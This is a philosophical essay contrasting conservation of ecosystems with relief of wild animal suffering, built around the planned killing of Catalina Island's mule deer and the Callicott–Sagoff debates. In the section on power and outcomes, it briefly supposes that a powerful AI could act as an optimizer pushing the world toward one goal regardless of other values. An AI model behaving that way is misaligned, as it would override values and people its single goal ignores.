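# Preserving ecosystems or relieving wild animal suffering: two goals and what each would do at scale

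## Valuing animals and valuing ecosystems

Conservationists mostly want to preserve species, ecosystems and the natural processes that shaped them. A smaller and newer movement, made up largely of philosophers and animal advocates, wants the animals in those ecosystems to have better lives. It focuses on wild animal suffering, which is the suffering of animals living outside human care, whether people or nature cause it. In *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, the philosophers Sandler and Palmer (2025) argue that managing land for animal welfare is generally antithetical to managing it for ecological and evolutionary processes, because predation, privation and competition are essential to those processes and also make animals suffer.

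The conflict is easiest to see in a place small enough that somebody has counted the animals.

### The deer on Catalina Island

Santa Catalina Island, off the coast of Los Angeles, had no deer until about 1930, when the state introduced mule deer for hunting. No animal on the island preys on them. The herd varies with rainfall from about 500 to more than 1,800, according to the Catalina Island Conservancy's *Deer Removal Methodologies* (2023), and the deer suffer from thirst and starvation. The Conservancy, the nonprofit that owns most of the island, is mainly concerned about the plants, which evolved without browsing animals and have no defences against them. At least 60 plant and animal species live only on Catalina, according to the Conservancy's *Catalina Island Restoration Project*, and more than 42 of the island's plant species face extinction if nobody acts.

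So what should anyone do about the deer?

The Catalina Island Conservancy plans to kill all of the island's mule deer, which numbered about 2,165 in the latest survey. Under the plan in its *Island Restoration*, professional marksmen on the ground would shoot them over several years. The state issued the permit in January 2026. It exempted the project from the usual environmental review on the grounds that the work serves only native wildlife and its habitat, according to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Catalina Island Restoration Project* (2026). The killing could begin on September 1, and a county supervisor has asked the governor to stop it, according to MyNewsLA's *Supervisor Hahn Urges Gov. Newsom to Revoke Catalina Deer Eradication* (2026). For someone who values the island's ecosystem, this is close to an easy case because mule deer, unlike the threatened plants,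 are common on the mainland.

For someone who values the deer, the plan is harder to judge than it looks. The Conservancy argues that shooting is kinder than starvation, and the president of the American Association of Wildlife Veterinarians called an earlier version of the plan humane in a letter on file with Los Angeles County. But that argument considers only how the deer die. Shooting the whole herd also removes all the years that these deer and their descendants would have lived, and whether that is a loss depends on how good those years would have been.

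Predators are the classic remedy for too many deer. Nobody proposes wolves for Catalina, where the Conservancy considered mountain lions and coyotes but rejected them as a danger to people and rare native animals. On an island where wolves and deer had lived together until people killed the wolves, many conservationists would want the wolves back. Someone who cares about the individual deer would see fewer of them starve but more of them chased and bitten to death, every year the wolves remained.

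Feeding, which California forbids, helps the deer that are hungry now, but it also leads to more fawns, more browsing and a larger herd to go hungry in the next drought. Even someone who cares only about deer has reason to oppose feeding unless something else limits the herd's size. Contraceptives would do that without killing, so many animal advocates would naturally choose them first. The Catalina Island Conservancy objects that nobody can dose and re-dose more than 2,000 deer across 48,000 rugged acres. A better drug could solve this practical problem, but the herd would still eat the plants while it slowly shrank.

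Doing nothing would let both the starvation and the damage to the plants continue, which few people in the dispute want. Quarnstrom (2026) reports in *A September 1 Court Date Could Be the Last Chance* that opponents of the cull would rather fence off parts of the island and keep a smaller, managed herd.

The Conservancy's staff catch hundreds of Catalina Island foxes every year to weigh them, vaccinate them and treat them for parasites. The foxes get this care because they are rare, live only on Catalina and were nearly wiped out by a distemper outbreak in 1999, not because anyone claims that a fox feels more than a deer does.

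### What counts for its own sake

Treating the fox and the deer so differently makes sense under ecocentrism, the view that species, ecosystems or natural processes matter for their own sake, apart from anyone's experience. It makes much less sense under sentientism, the view that all sentient beings, and only they, matter morally for their own sake. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Sandler and Palmer report general agreement that all mammals and birds are sentient, and strong evidence that reptiles, amphibians, bony fish and cephalopods such as octopuses are too. Recent research suggests that crabs and their relatives are sentient, but researchers still dispute whether insects are. If they are, a sentientist on Catalina has to ask how the return of native shrubs would affect a vast number of insects, and those effects may matter far more than the effects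 on the deer.

Philosophers describe the underlying split as one between individualism, which locates moral value in single organisms, and holism, which locates it in wholes such as species and ecosystems. Sentientism is one individualist view, and biocentrism is another. Biocentrists, the best known of whom is Paul Taylor in *Respect for Nature* (1986), hold that every living organism counts, whether or not it can feel. A biocentrist would count each seedling that a deer eats, even one of a common weed, whereas an ecocentrist can pull up ten thousand of those weeds to save one rare species and see no loss.

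People can also protect nature purely for its use to them. Much of the public argument on Catalina is of this kind. The Conservancy says the deer turn shrubland into flammable grassland, while the county's fire chief warns that removing them will let fine fuels build up and endanger Avalon, the island's town. This disagreement is about human safety, and it would be the same if neither deer nor plants mattered in themselves.

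Valuing something "for its own sake" can mean two things, which McFarland (2026), in *Intrinsic Value*, separates using a distinction of Sandler's. People create subjective intrinsic value when they value art, mementos or old buildings for what they are rather than for their uses. Damaging a treasured building wrongs the people who treasure it. A person has objective intrinsic value, which would exist whatever anyone thought, and an attack on a person wrongs that person. Ecocentrism in the sense used here is the stronger claim that ecosystems have objective intrinsic value. A sentientist can readily accept that ecosystems have subjective intrinsic value, since people who love a forest are sentient and its loss hurts them. McFarland thinks the intrinsic value of species and ecosystems is worth defending even if it is only subjective.

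The best-known statement of the ecocentric position comes from Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) he wrote that a thing is right when it "tends to preserve the integrity, stability, and beauty of ...", and wrong when it tends otherwise. The biotic community is the whole set of living things in a place together with the relations among them. Leopold had deer in mind as much as anything. As a young man he shot wolves in the belief that fewer wolves meant more deer, and he later watched deer strip mountainsides bare and then starve. In his maxim a deer appears only as a member of the community, and its claim to stay depends on what it does there. (The Conservancy tolerates the island's bison, which mostly graze on invasive grasses.)

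Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, which he set out in the 1970s, starts with individuals rather than ecosystems. It holds that like interests should count alike, whatever the species of the being that has them. If a deer and a fox are equally thirsty, their thirst counts equally, and the fox's rarity adds nothing unless it affects how some sentient being's life goes. Singer does not conclude that a deer and a human should get the same treatment or that their interests are the same, since most humans have more interests, and more complicated ones.

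The two principles can recommend the same act, but always for somewhat different reasons. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s that nobody can consistently be both an environmentalist and an animal liberationist.

### What an ecocentrist may want kept

Ecocentrists can want several different things. One is to keep all of a place's native species. By that measure, Catalina succeeds if every native plant and animal species is still there in a century, even if keeping them takes a lot of work, as it does now. The Catalina Island Conservancy runs a 20-year programme against invasive plants and has 34 audio devices listening for birds. It plans to find the last deer with drones, trained dogs and sterilized "sentinel" deer that lead staff to the others.

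Conservation can also aim to preserve the processes that shaped the species, such as predation, competition, disease, fire and natural selection. Somebody who cares mainly about these should feel uneasy about vaccinating the foxes against distemper, because resistance evolves, if at all, when some foxes die of the disease and others survive. The same person would probably find a seed bank a poor substitute for a living hillside, even if the bank held every species.

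Some people also value freedom from human control. To them a place is wild because nobody is running it, and a Catalina with every fox vaccinated and every weed on a watch list has lost what they valued, even if it gains species. Sandler and Palmer say conservation has largely deferred to the spontaneity of natural systems, even when it intervenes heavily, but that deference is hard to find on Catalina.

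How much an ecocentrist's goal conflicts with animal welfare depends on which of these targets it includes. People could in principle preserve every species in surroundings where few animals starve. Preserving predation means that prey animals suffer, because predation consists of catching and eating them. Keeping nature free from human control rules out large rescue programmes for animals, and much of ordinary conservation too.

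### What a sentientist may want

Sentientists also disagree among themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each deer in a herd of 1,000 will have 10 units of good experience and 6 of bad over its life. Someone who wants only *less suffering* counts 6,000 units of bad experience, all of which would disappear if the herd did. Someone who wants *more happiness minus suffering* counts a net 4 units of good per deer, so the end of the herd would be a loss of 4,000. If each life instead had 6 units of good and 10 of bad, the lives would be net-negative, meaning that they contain more bad experience than good, weighted by intensity and duration. Both people would then prefer that the herd not exist.

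Nobody has such figures for real deer. Some people also think that an animal's welfare includes more than its feelings, and that living in the way natural to its species is part of a good life, even when it causes pain.

Someone who wants *respect for rights* does not do such a sum. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), argued that an animal with a life that matters to it has a value that nobody may trade away for a better total. On his view, it is wrong to shoot a deer either to protect rare plants or because its life will probably be miserable. Regan mostly advised leaving wild animals alone. Other defenders of animal rights, including the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, think that animals are owed protection from hunger, disease and even predators, so people who accept animal rights can still disagree about whether to intervene.

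### Harm from nature, and the duty to help

Natural processes, such as parasites, cold or a failed rainy season, cause most of the harm that wild animals suffer. This is called naturogenic harm, as opposed to anthropogenic harm, which people cause. The starvation of Catalina's deer is hard to classify because drought causes it, but people put the deer on an island with no predators and little to eat in dry years. The petition *Stop the Catalina Island Deer Killings* appeals to this history, pointing out that the deer did not choose to be brought there.

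The origin of a harm matters because of an old distinction between negative duties, which are duties not to harm or wrong others, and positive duties, which are duties to help them. Sandler and Palmer illustrate positive duties with a hiker who finds an injured, dehydrated stranger in remote country. Most people think the hiker should help, although the hiker did nothing to cause the injury. If the hiker instead finds a tortoise that has flipped onto its back and will die there, the tortoise is also suffering, and helping it is easier than helping the stranger. Anyone who says that the tortoise has no claim to help needs a reason other than its species.

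Supporters of compassionate conservation keep conservation's aims but limit the means used to pursue them. The movement's stronger forms reject killing animals for conservation goals. Sandler and Palmer compare that limit to informed consent in medicine, which restricts what doctors may do to a patient without changing the goal of health. Advocates for wild animals go further. They count suffering whatever its cause, and they want reducing it to become the purpose of managing ecosystems. They use "intervention" to mean deliberate action in wild nature to improve the lives of the animals there, so shooting deer to save plants does not qualify.

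One serious reply is that duties to help depend on relationships. People owe more to their own children than to strangers, and perhaps more to a dog they have adopted than to a deer in a forest. On Catalina, though, this seems to support helping the deer, since people created their predicament. Another objection is that the tortoise example makes helping look too simple, because nobody is harmed when a hiker turns it over. A deer kept alive on the island eats its seedlings, and a healthy fox eats mice. In an ecosystem, helping some animals usually harms others, so critics doubt that even a vaccination programme necessarily raises overall welfare.

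### Catastrophe by one standard, success by another

The world has lost a large share of its wild vertebrates in the past 50 years. Sandler and Palmer mention the uncomfortable implication that if most of those animals' lives were bad, and nobody could have improved them, a person who cares only about welfare would seem to have to call the loss good news. Critics offer this as a reason to reject the view. It also shows that "catastrophe" has to be defined *relative to a standard of value* in a dispute like this one. An outcome is a catastrophe by a given standard when it is far worse, by that standard, than other outcomes that were within reach, and nobody can easily undo it. This definition leaves open which standard is right. An ecocentrist and a sentientist might agree on every fact about a continent without predators and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe or a triumph.

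The two goals conflict little when the people pursuing them have little power. For about two decades the Conservancy relied on recreational hunters to limit the number of deer. In 2024 it issued 754 tags and hunters killed 379 deer, yet the latest survey still found the largest herd since 2016. Anyone who loved the deer could accept that. Marksmen with drones, dogs, nets and a permit to remove every deer are harder to accept, although the reason for wanting fewer deer has hardly changed.

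Let *E*(*x*) be the value of an outcome *x* by an ecocentrist's standard and *S*(*x*) its value by a sentientist's. An agent that cares only about *E* picks the outcome with the highest *E* among those within its power. More power adds outcomes to that set, so the best available *E* can only rise or stay the same. *S* may rise or fall, because the agent ignores it, and a larger set is more likely to contain an outcome that is slightly better on *E* and terrible on *S*. The same holds in reverse for an agent that cares only about *S*. The extreme case is an optimizer, an agent that pushes the world as far as it can towards one stated goal, and a powerful AI might be one.

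Advocates for wild animals currently propose vaccination, fertility control and rescue from bad weather, much of which a conservationist could accept. Some hope eventually to redesign predators so that they no longer hunt, but they agree that nobody could responsibly attempt this now, because too little is known and too much could go wrong. That is a good reason to wait, though it gets weaker as knowledge and technology improve.

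## The argument that environmentalists cannot be animal liberationists

In the 1970s, many people considered animal liberation, the movement named after Peter Singer's 1975 book, a branch of environmental ethics. Both asked people to give moral weight to something other than humans. The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980) that the two were rivals.

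Philosophers had been treating the debate over animals as two-sided. Humanists held that only human beings count morally, and defenders of animals held that anything able to suffer does. Callicott added a third side, Leopold's ecocentric "land ethic". He thought the humanists and the defenders of animals had more in common with each other than with Leopold, because both place value in individuals and disagree only about which ones.

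Callicott wrote that killing a deer may be a duty where deer are too numerous. He thought a lynx deserves special care because it is rare, although anyone who consistently adds up pain must see it as a murderer that toys with its victims. In his view, honey bees have a stronger moral claim than rabbits, which probably feel more but do less to keep an ecosystem working. If a farmer lets dairy cows wander in a steep, shady wood above a trout stream, the cows enjoy themselves but ruin the wood and the stream.

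Callicott also denied that pain is evil. He argued that animals learn from pain that something is wrong with their bodies, and that a mammal that felt none would have a lethal defect. But this information is of little use to a deer that wolves have already pulled down. He accused the defenders of animals of "a world-denying or rather a life-loathing philosophy", and argued that if nature as a whole is good, then pain and death are good too. A whole can be good, however, and still have bad parts. The philosopher Jennifer Everett (2001), in *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation*, points out that someone can think this world would be better without its latest hurricane and still not reject the world. In the same way, someone can call the pain of a hunted deer bad and still value predation for its other effects. The philosopher Ty Raterman adds that people can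 lament predation without committing themselves to preventing it.

### Regan's charge of "environmental fascism"

Callicott wrote that an individual deer becomes less precious as deer become more numerous, and that environmentalists apply the same logic to humans. He wrote that the human population should perhaps be about twice that of bears.

In 1983, Tom Regan objected that Leopold's maxim allows people to sacrifice an individual for the greater biotic good. He called this "environmental fascism" and said it was incompatible with a belief in rights. The philosopher Dale Jamieson quotes the passage in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic* (1998) as a sign of how bitter the quarrel became.

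The charge follows from Regan's refusal to sacrifice individuals for a better total. In a new preface to *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) explains that his clearest examples of animals with this protection are mentally normal mammals at least a year old. This protection therefore covers a grown deer on Catalina but not a shrub, however rare.

Callicott later backed away from what he had written about people. By 1995 he held that the land ethic leaves ordinary human morality intact and gives it priority. That answers Regan's objection where humans are concerned, but under the land ethic deer may still be killed to keep a hillside healthy.

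### Sagoff's argument

Sagoff (1984), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, recast the dispute as one about consistency. He distinguishes two reasons for concern about animals. One is that people should not be cruel to them, which nobody denies and which has little to do with wild nature. The other is that people should relieve animals' suffering "however it is caused". Sagoff thinks animal liberation is philosophically interesting only if it includes this stronger claim. He cites the philosopher D. G. Ritchie, who had asked decades earlier whether people who must stop a hunter from killing a deer must also stop a cat from killing a mouse.

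Put as numbered steps, the argument is this:

1. Animal suffering creates a duty to relieve it, whatever its cause, when people can do so at a reasonable cost.
2. Most animal suffering occurs in the wild.
3. People could relieve much of it at a reasonable cost.
4. Relieving it would destroy the natural systems that environmentalists protect.
5. So an animal liberationist must be willing to sacrifice those systems, which an environmentalist cannot accept.

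The American government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to store surplus grain. Sagoff then proposes lacing that grain with contraceptives and putting it out for wild animals, so that fewer would be born to an early and horrible death. He also suggests turning national parks into farms, having families adopt starving deer as pets, and heating the dens of animals that would otherwise freeze. Birds could eat soy protein made to look and smell like earthworms instead of real ones.

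He says he does not care whether his readers laugh. An environmentalist has to read the list as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it leads to something absurd. But a liberationist has to treat it as a serious position, at least if she is a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce.

The conclusion depends heavily on Sagoff's definitions. He defines an environmentalist as someone who will sacrifice individual animals to preserve ecosystems, and an animal liberationist as someone who will sacrifice ecosystems to protect individual animals, so nobody can consistently be both. But many people give some weight to both goals and fit neither definition. As Jamieson says, many belong to both environmental and animal groups and feel no tension. Sagoff can show such people only that they will sometimes have to choose. How often, and how painfully, depends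 on whether his premises are true.

### Is there a duty whatever the cause?

A utilitarian can hardly deny the first premise. Hunger feels the same to a deer whether a fence or a drought has caused it.

Defenders of animal rights object that Sagoff's argument applies only to utilitarians. Regan held that people have a duty to help animals whose rights somebody is violating. On his view, a wolf cannot violate a sheep's rights because it is not a moral agent, so this duty does not extend to the sheep. Everett thinks the same reasoning would wrongly imply that bystanders have no duty to rescue a child from a mountain lion, which violates no rights either, though everybody agrees that they should.

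She proposes a different rule. When a harm involves no injustice, people must help only if creatures of that kind ordinarily need such help to flourish according to their nature. Human beings could not flourish without relying on one another for rescue, whereas deer flourish as deer without anyone protecting them from lions. This gives the answers most people want, but it fits poorly with a theory that places all value in individuals. A deer caught by a lion is not flourishing, and it is not obvious why the success of other deer should determine what people owe this one. The rule may also require some help for Catalina's deer, since Regan would count bringing them there for hunting as an injustice.

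Sagoff anticipated an objection based on rights. He draws on the philosopher Henry Shue, who argued that human beings have basic rights to physical security and subsistence, without which they could not enjoy any other right. These rights entitle people to help, so a government that could feed its hungry citizens but does not has failed to meet them, even if it did not cause the hunger. Sagoff argues that if animals have rights in the same sense as people, then people who leave wild animals to die of hunger or disease fail to respect the animals' rights.

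This is a strong reply to anyone who simply extends human rights to wild animals. It is weaker against Regan, who can accept that animals have a right not to be harmed without accepting a general right to rescue. He would then leave most wild animals alone. Environmentalists could largely accept that, but they would disagree with him when they wanted to shoot some of the animals.

Sagoff also makes what I think is a better objection, that rights belong to individuals, while environmentalists mostly want to protect species and systems. A whale does not gain new rights when its species becomes endangered, so the duty to save the species must come from somewhere else. Regan had hoped that the biotic community would take care of itself if people respected the rights of its members. Sagoff replies that this is an empirical claim and that it is false. Ernest Partridge (1984), in *Three Wrong Leads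 in a Search for an Environmental Ethic*, likewise concludes that Regan fails to build an environmental ethic on individual rights. Catalina is a fair test, because the deer there would go on eating the rare plants even if everyone respected the rights of every deer.

So a rights theorist can escape the duty to remake nature. She escapes the conflict with conservation only where conservation does not require killing.

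### Could people actually relieve it?

Few people in this debate dispute that there is an enormous amount of suffering in the wild. Callicott wrote that animals on farms and in laboratories suffer no more than wild animals do from predation, disease, starvation and cold. Sagoff's second premise requires only that most animal suffering occurs in the wild, not that wild animals' lives are bad on balance.

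Critics of animal liberation often argue that if hunting is wrong because it hurts deer, then people should prevent predation too, since a pack of hyenas causes more pain than a skilled hunter. Everett replies that a utilitarian should compare the results of intervening and not intervening, rather than the pain caused by hyenas and hunters. Everett argues that stopping predation would leave predators frustrated and suffering, and that their prey would multiply until people had to shoot the prey animals. Since that outcome is worse than leaving predation alone, a utilitarian has no duty to bring it about.

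This is a convincing reason to leave predators alone today. But it is a forecast, and a utilitarian who relies on it has already granted that she would have to intervene if the forecast changed. It also covers only predation, while Sagoff had in mind disease, parasites, hunger and cold as well. Vaccinating Catalina's foxes against distemper does not set off a chain of disasters, although more foxes presumably means fewer mice.

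The philosopher Gary Comstock answered the mock proposals in 1988, in a passage that Everett quotes. He wrote that a starving deer has a great interest in finding food and little in becoming a pet. Birds want a rainy lawn full of worms and would get nothing from textured soy, and an animal looking for a place to hibernate has no use for a space heater. He is right that Sagoff's schemes would make many animals miserable, so a liberationist has her own reasons to reject them. But she could still look for better ones. The contraceptive grain, for instance, would leave the animals in the wild but with fewer young. Its faults are practical, because nobody could control which species ate it or how much, and predators might starve as their prey grew scarce.

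The replies by Everett and Comstock therefore cast doubt on the third premise for many methods but do not refute it. In *Policing Nature*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2003) suggests that concern for animals' welfare and a policy of not interfering with nature are less compatible than most people suppose.

### Would relief destroy what environmentalists protect?

Turning Yellowstone into a farm would destroy almost anything an environmentalist could care about, but vaccinating its wolves would leave all the species in place. Only an environmentalist who wanted natural selection to run its course would lose much. Sagoff seems to have this kind of environmentalist in mind, since he describes the environmentalist as concerned with preserving evolutionary processes. The fourth premise is much more plausible for someone with that concern than for someone who wants to prevent extinctions and does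 not mind how it is done.

Jamieson makes a deeper objection, that a liberationist can want wild nature preserved for its own sake. He distinguishes the source of value from the things that have it, which people often confuse. He thinks a universe without sentient beings would have no value, but it does not follow that only sentient beings are valuable. Sentient beings have what he calls *primary* value, because their lives can go better or worse from their own point of view. Forests and rivers have *derivative* value, which rests on their place in the lives of sentient beings. Derivative value can be large, and people can value a thing for its own sake even when its value is derivative.

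Jamieson gives the example of Churchill, who moved works of art out of London during the Second World War to protect them from bombing, using resources that could have saved lives. Jamieson thinks this may well have been right. If paintings can sometimes outweigh human lives, then a wilderness can sometimes outweigh animal lives, and a liberationist can defend wild rivers as strongly as any ecocentrist.

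I find this convincing about forests and rivers but much less so about predation. A painting hurts no one, and saving it leads to deaths only because the money could have saved lives instead. But preserving predation also preserves the injuries it causes every year, and Jamieson holds that the injured animals have primary value. People who admire the wilderness would have to gain a great deal from it to outweigh those injuries. Callicott (1998), in *'Back Together Again' Again*, welcomes the theory but notes that Jamieson does not say when derivative value should outweigh primary value, the question that divides environmentalists and animal liberationists.

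Jamieson also argues, more practically, that environmentalists and liberationists both oppose people who poison water, drive whales to extinction or clear rainforest for cattle, and that animals need somewhere to live. Callicott agrees about the common enemies but doubts that concern for animals always favours preservation. Spotted owls may need old forest, while deer thrive on the tender shoots that grow after logging. Someone who cares equally about every deer and every owl would have to count them before deciding whether to oppose the logging.

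### Callicott's nested communities

By the late 1980s Callicott regretted the split he had helped to cause. In *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Back Together Again*, Callicott (1988) tried to unite the two under one theory, which he defended again ten years later. He holds that duties arise from membership in communities. Each person belongs to a family, a country, a global human community, a "mixed" community of people and domestic animals (an idea he takes from the philosopher Mary Midgley), and a biotic community that also includes wild animals and plants. People owe different things to the members of each community.

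When duties clash, Callicott applies two rules. Duties from older and closer communities come before those from newer and more distant ones, but duties that serve stronger interests come before those that serve weaker ones. For example, parents should feed their own children before other people's, but they should not buy their own children luxuries while the neighbours' children go hungry.

The philosopher Gary Varner tested the theory on logging in the Pacific Northwest by imagining that a law to save the spotted owl would put 10,000 loggers out of work. Loggers belong to a closer community than owls do, so it seems that Callicott must vote against the law. Callicott replies that the law protects stronger interests, and that these take priority. The owl faces extinction and the forest faces destruction, while the loggers could be compensated for their losses.

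That may be the right verdict, but the theory alone does not establish it. Callicott writes in the same paper that species and ecosystems have no interests of their own. If so, it is hard to see what strong interest, apart from those of the individual animals living in the forest, outweighs the loggers' interest in their work. Callicott has to decide how much the survival of a species matters before he can use his rules to rank it.

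The rules help even less in a conflict between wild deer and wild plants, because both belong to the biotic community and closeness favours neither. A sentientist will say that only the deer have interests, while an ecocentrist will say that the loss of a species is far worse than the death of a deer. Callicott's theory can settle such conflicts only for people who already agree on these points. It also assumes that a wild animal's place in the biotic community determines what people owe it, which a liberationist denies.

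An animal liberationist may also object to Callicott's view of domestic animals. He is a vegetarian on environmental grounds, but he thinks an ancient, implicit contract allows people to eat farm animals that they have sheltered, fed and killed painlessly.

### Agreement in practice

Varner thinks the two sides can agree on a good deal without settling any of this. As Jamieson reports, Varner defends "therapeutic hunting", meaning hunting intended to secure the overall welfare of the hunted species, the integrity of its ecosystem, or both. If a deer herd has outgrown its food supply, shooting some of the animals may spare the rest from starvation and save the plants. Varner argues that liberationists can support this kind of hunting and that it is the only kind environmentalists *have* to support.

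Varner's case works best when the same cull serves both aims. A utilitarian can accept such a cull if being shot hurts less than starving and the remaining deer do better. Regan could not, since a deer that has done nothing wrong dies for the benefit of others. Varner's definition also covers shooting that helps only the ecosystem, but a liberationist has no obvious reason to support that. On Catalina, thinning the herd might well be therapeutic for the deer, but removing all of them is not, unless their lives contain more bad than good.

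Contraceptives can widen the agreement between environmentalists and animal liberationists, but not always. In the 1990s, scientists working for South Africa's national parks tested them on elephants in Kruger National Park as an alternative to culling. The Humane Society of the United States supported the work, but the World Wide Fund for Nature was divided, and its local branch opposed it.

Sagoff was wrong that nobody can care about both animals and ecosystems, but he identified a conflict of principle that his critics have mostly postponed addressing. Much of the agreement they found between the two positions depends on how little people can do to help wild animals. In 1984 nobody took heated dens seriously because nobody could have built enough of them to matter. A utilitarian who leaves predators alone because intervention would make things worse has to reconsider whenever someone invents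 a better method. An environmentalist who sided with her against loggers and polluters may then find that they agreed only because intervening was too expensive or too dangerous.

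## Does suffering outweigh happiness in the wild?

Sagoff's argument depended only on the premise that most animal suffering occurs in the wild. People who want to change whole ecosystems for the animals' sake usually rely on a stronger claim, either that most wild animals have net-negative lives or that wild animals' total suffering exceeds their total happiness. These claims differ because a few long, happy lives can outweigh many short, bad ones. People can justify treating a sick deer without either claim, but both matter when someone proposes letting a habitat disappear or defends one on the grounds that its animals are happy.

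### The argument from reproduction

The main argument for the pessimistic view starts with the number of young. In a population that is neither growing nor shrinking, each female leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed, one to replace her and one to replace the father. The rest die before they can breed, mostly from hunger, disease or predators. In many-offspring species (r-selected species in the literature), that is nearly all the young. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Ng (1995) lists 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a bullfrog's brood and 2 million in one spawning of the common scallop.

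Suppose a female has *n* young in her lifetime. The two survivors have lives worth *h* each, and each of the others has a short life that is bad by an amount *s*. The total is

2*h* − (*n* − 2)*s*

which is negative whenever *h*/*s* is below (*n* − 2)/2. That threshold is simply the number of young that die for each one that survives. For a lioness with 20 cubs it is 9, so a surviving lion's life has to be at least nine times as good as an early death is bad. For a mouse with 1,000 young the threshold is 499, and for a cod with a million it is 499,999. (These are round numbers for illustration, and no wild mouse has anything like 1,000 young.)

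Two things make the cod's very high threshold possible to meet. First, most young cod die as eggs or tiny larvae, which may feel nothing. If the chance that a young animal is sentient when it dies is *p*, the threshold falls to *p*(*n* − 2)/2, so a chance of 1% lowers the cod's to about 5,000. Second, dying may be very short compared with an adult life. The table below takes a cod with a million young, two of which survive and live 16 years each. It shows how intense the suffering of dying would have to be, as a multiple of the adults' average happiness, for total suffering to equal total happiness.

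| Chance that the young are sentient when they die | Dying takes 10 seconds | Dying takes 10 minutes | Dying takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 101 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| 1% | about 10,100 | 168 | 1.2 |

People who think that cod larvae probably feel nothing and die in seconds can be fairly confident that happiness outweighs suffering among cod, provided adult cod are happy at all. But those who think the larvae starve slowly and feel it can be just as confident of the opposite.

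The chance of sentience hardly matters for lions, since few people doubt that a starving cub suffers. Suppose a surviving lion has ten good years, and a day of starvation is 100 times as bad for a cub as a day of the survivor's life is good. If each of the nine cubs that die for every survivor starves for one day, their suffering cancels out 900 of the survivor's 3,650 good days. If each starves for a week, it cancels out 6,300 days, and the total is negative. This ignores any pleasure the cubs had before they went hungry.

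Ng uses an example to show that natural selection need not favour the number of young that is best for the animals' welfare. In it, each young animal that survives has a welfare of +2 and each one that dies has −1. If a parent has ten young and three survive, their total welfare is −1, whereas if it has five and two survive, the total is +1. Selection favours having ten because more of them survive.

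### Horta's cod

The philosopher Horta (2010), in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, applies the argument to the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He divides an estimated stock of 33,700 tons by 33.7 kilograms per fish, which gives a million adults, and supposes that each lays 2 million eggs. He gives each egg a 10% chance of becoming a young fish and each young fish a 10% chance of being sentient, and assumes that each sentient one suffers for ten seconds before it dies. The cod would then suffer for a total of 200 billion seconds, or about 6,338 years, each time they reproduce. Over six decades, the total is about 380,000 years.

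Horta calls these assumptions extremely conservative, but he doesn't count the adults' happiness. His 60-year total implies one spawning a year, and in a year a million adult cod live a total of a million years. So if the adults are happy on average, suffering exceeds happiness only when dying is at least 158 times as intense as their average happiness. Horta also assumes that every fish lays eggs, including the males, and correcting this doubles the figure to 316. One could reasonably think that being eaten alive is that intense, but Horta's calculation gives no reason to think so.

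The philosophers Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, reworked the example for a single brood. With Horta's percentages, 2 million eggs produce 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days, compared with two adult lives of 16 years each. They rate the suffering at 100 out of 100 and the adults' happiness at only 0.1, and report that happiness still outweighs suffering by a factor of more than eight. Their inputs actually give a factor of about five. They also treat one spawning as the female's lifetime output, although cod can spawn year after year. With these ratings, suffering overtakes happiness at the sixth spawning. If the adults' happiness were rated 1 out of 100, that would take more than 50 spawnings.

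Ten seconds may also be too short. According to the Prindle Institute, researchers estimated in 2025 that a rainbow trout taken out of the water suffers moderately to intensely for about ten minutes as it suffocates. That estimate is for caught fish. A larva that a predator swallows may die much faster, but one that starves may take much longer.

### How bad is dying, and how good is living?

In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2009) says he would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild, even assuming that life before death is good. He doubts that assumption, given the cold, hunger, disease and fear that wild animals face. He concludes that most animals probably suffer more than they enjoy, except perhaps those that live longer than about three years.

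His more cautious argument relies only on small animals, such as minnows and insects, which he thinks account for almost all the happiness and suffering in nature. Even those that reach adulthood often live only weeks or months more, which leaves little time for happiness to make up for a painful death. Reducing Suffering's *Estimating aggregate wild animal suffering from reproductive age and births per female* includes a calculator, based on a simplified model, that estimates more suffering for species with shorter lives because more deaths occur in any given period. The estimate also rises with the number of eggs each female lays, but often much less than proportionally.

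Browning and Veit think that such arguments exaggerate how bad death is. Predators usually kill quickly, because prey that is still alive may escape. An animal in shock may also feel little. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's own opioids reverses the effect. The explorer David Livingstone described feeling dreamy in the jaws of a lion and noticed his injuries only later. However, Livingstone escaped, and an animal that takes hours to die would still feel any delayed pain. Starvation and disease can last for days or weeks, and Browning and Veit can say only that such deaths are probably less intense.

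Browning and Veit make a stronger case about life before death. Writers on wild animal suffering tend to list the harms and leave out the pleasures. An animal that feels hunger also enjoys eating, and one that gets cold enjoys curling up in a den. Young animals play, and birds seem to enjoy singing. Browning and Veit also suggest that being alive may itself feel mildly good, since an animal that enjoys living has more reason to keep itself alive. They argue that changes in behaviour do not show that prey animals live in constant dread. Prey animals feed in different places when predators are around, but this could be caution without much fear, as when people look before crossing a road.

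Gloor (2026), in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, gives reasons to expect the opposite. Hunger has to keep feeling bad while an animal needs food, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking. There are also more ways for a body to be too hot, thirsty, sick or injured than for everything to be right. And an animal with arthritis or gut worms can suffer for months and still reproduce, whereas one in constant bliss would neglect to feed itself and die. This is a good reply to the idea of a pleasant baseline, but mild contentment would not stop an animal from feeding, and a mildly good feeling that lasts for years can add up to a lot of happiness.

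Browning and Veit's best point is that suffering doesn't necessarily outweigh happiness even if a large majority of lives are bad. The adult cod show how much difference a long life can make. But this reply is weaker for species with shorter adult lives. Suppose a fly lays 200 eggs, all of which become sentient, and its two surviving offspring each live for four weeks. If the other 198 take ten minutes to die, their suffering needs to be only about 41 times as intense as the survivors' happiness to outweigh it. Browning and Veit answer that very short lives contain few experiences and so add little to the total, but the total also depends on how many such lives there are.

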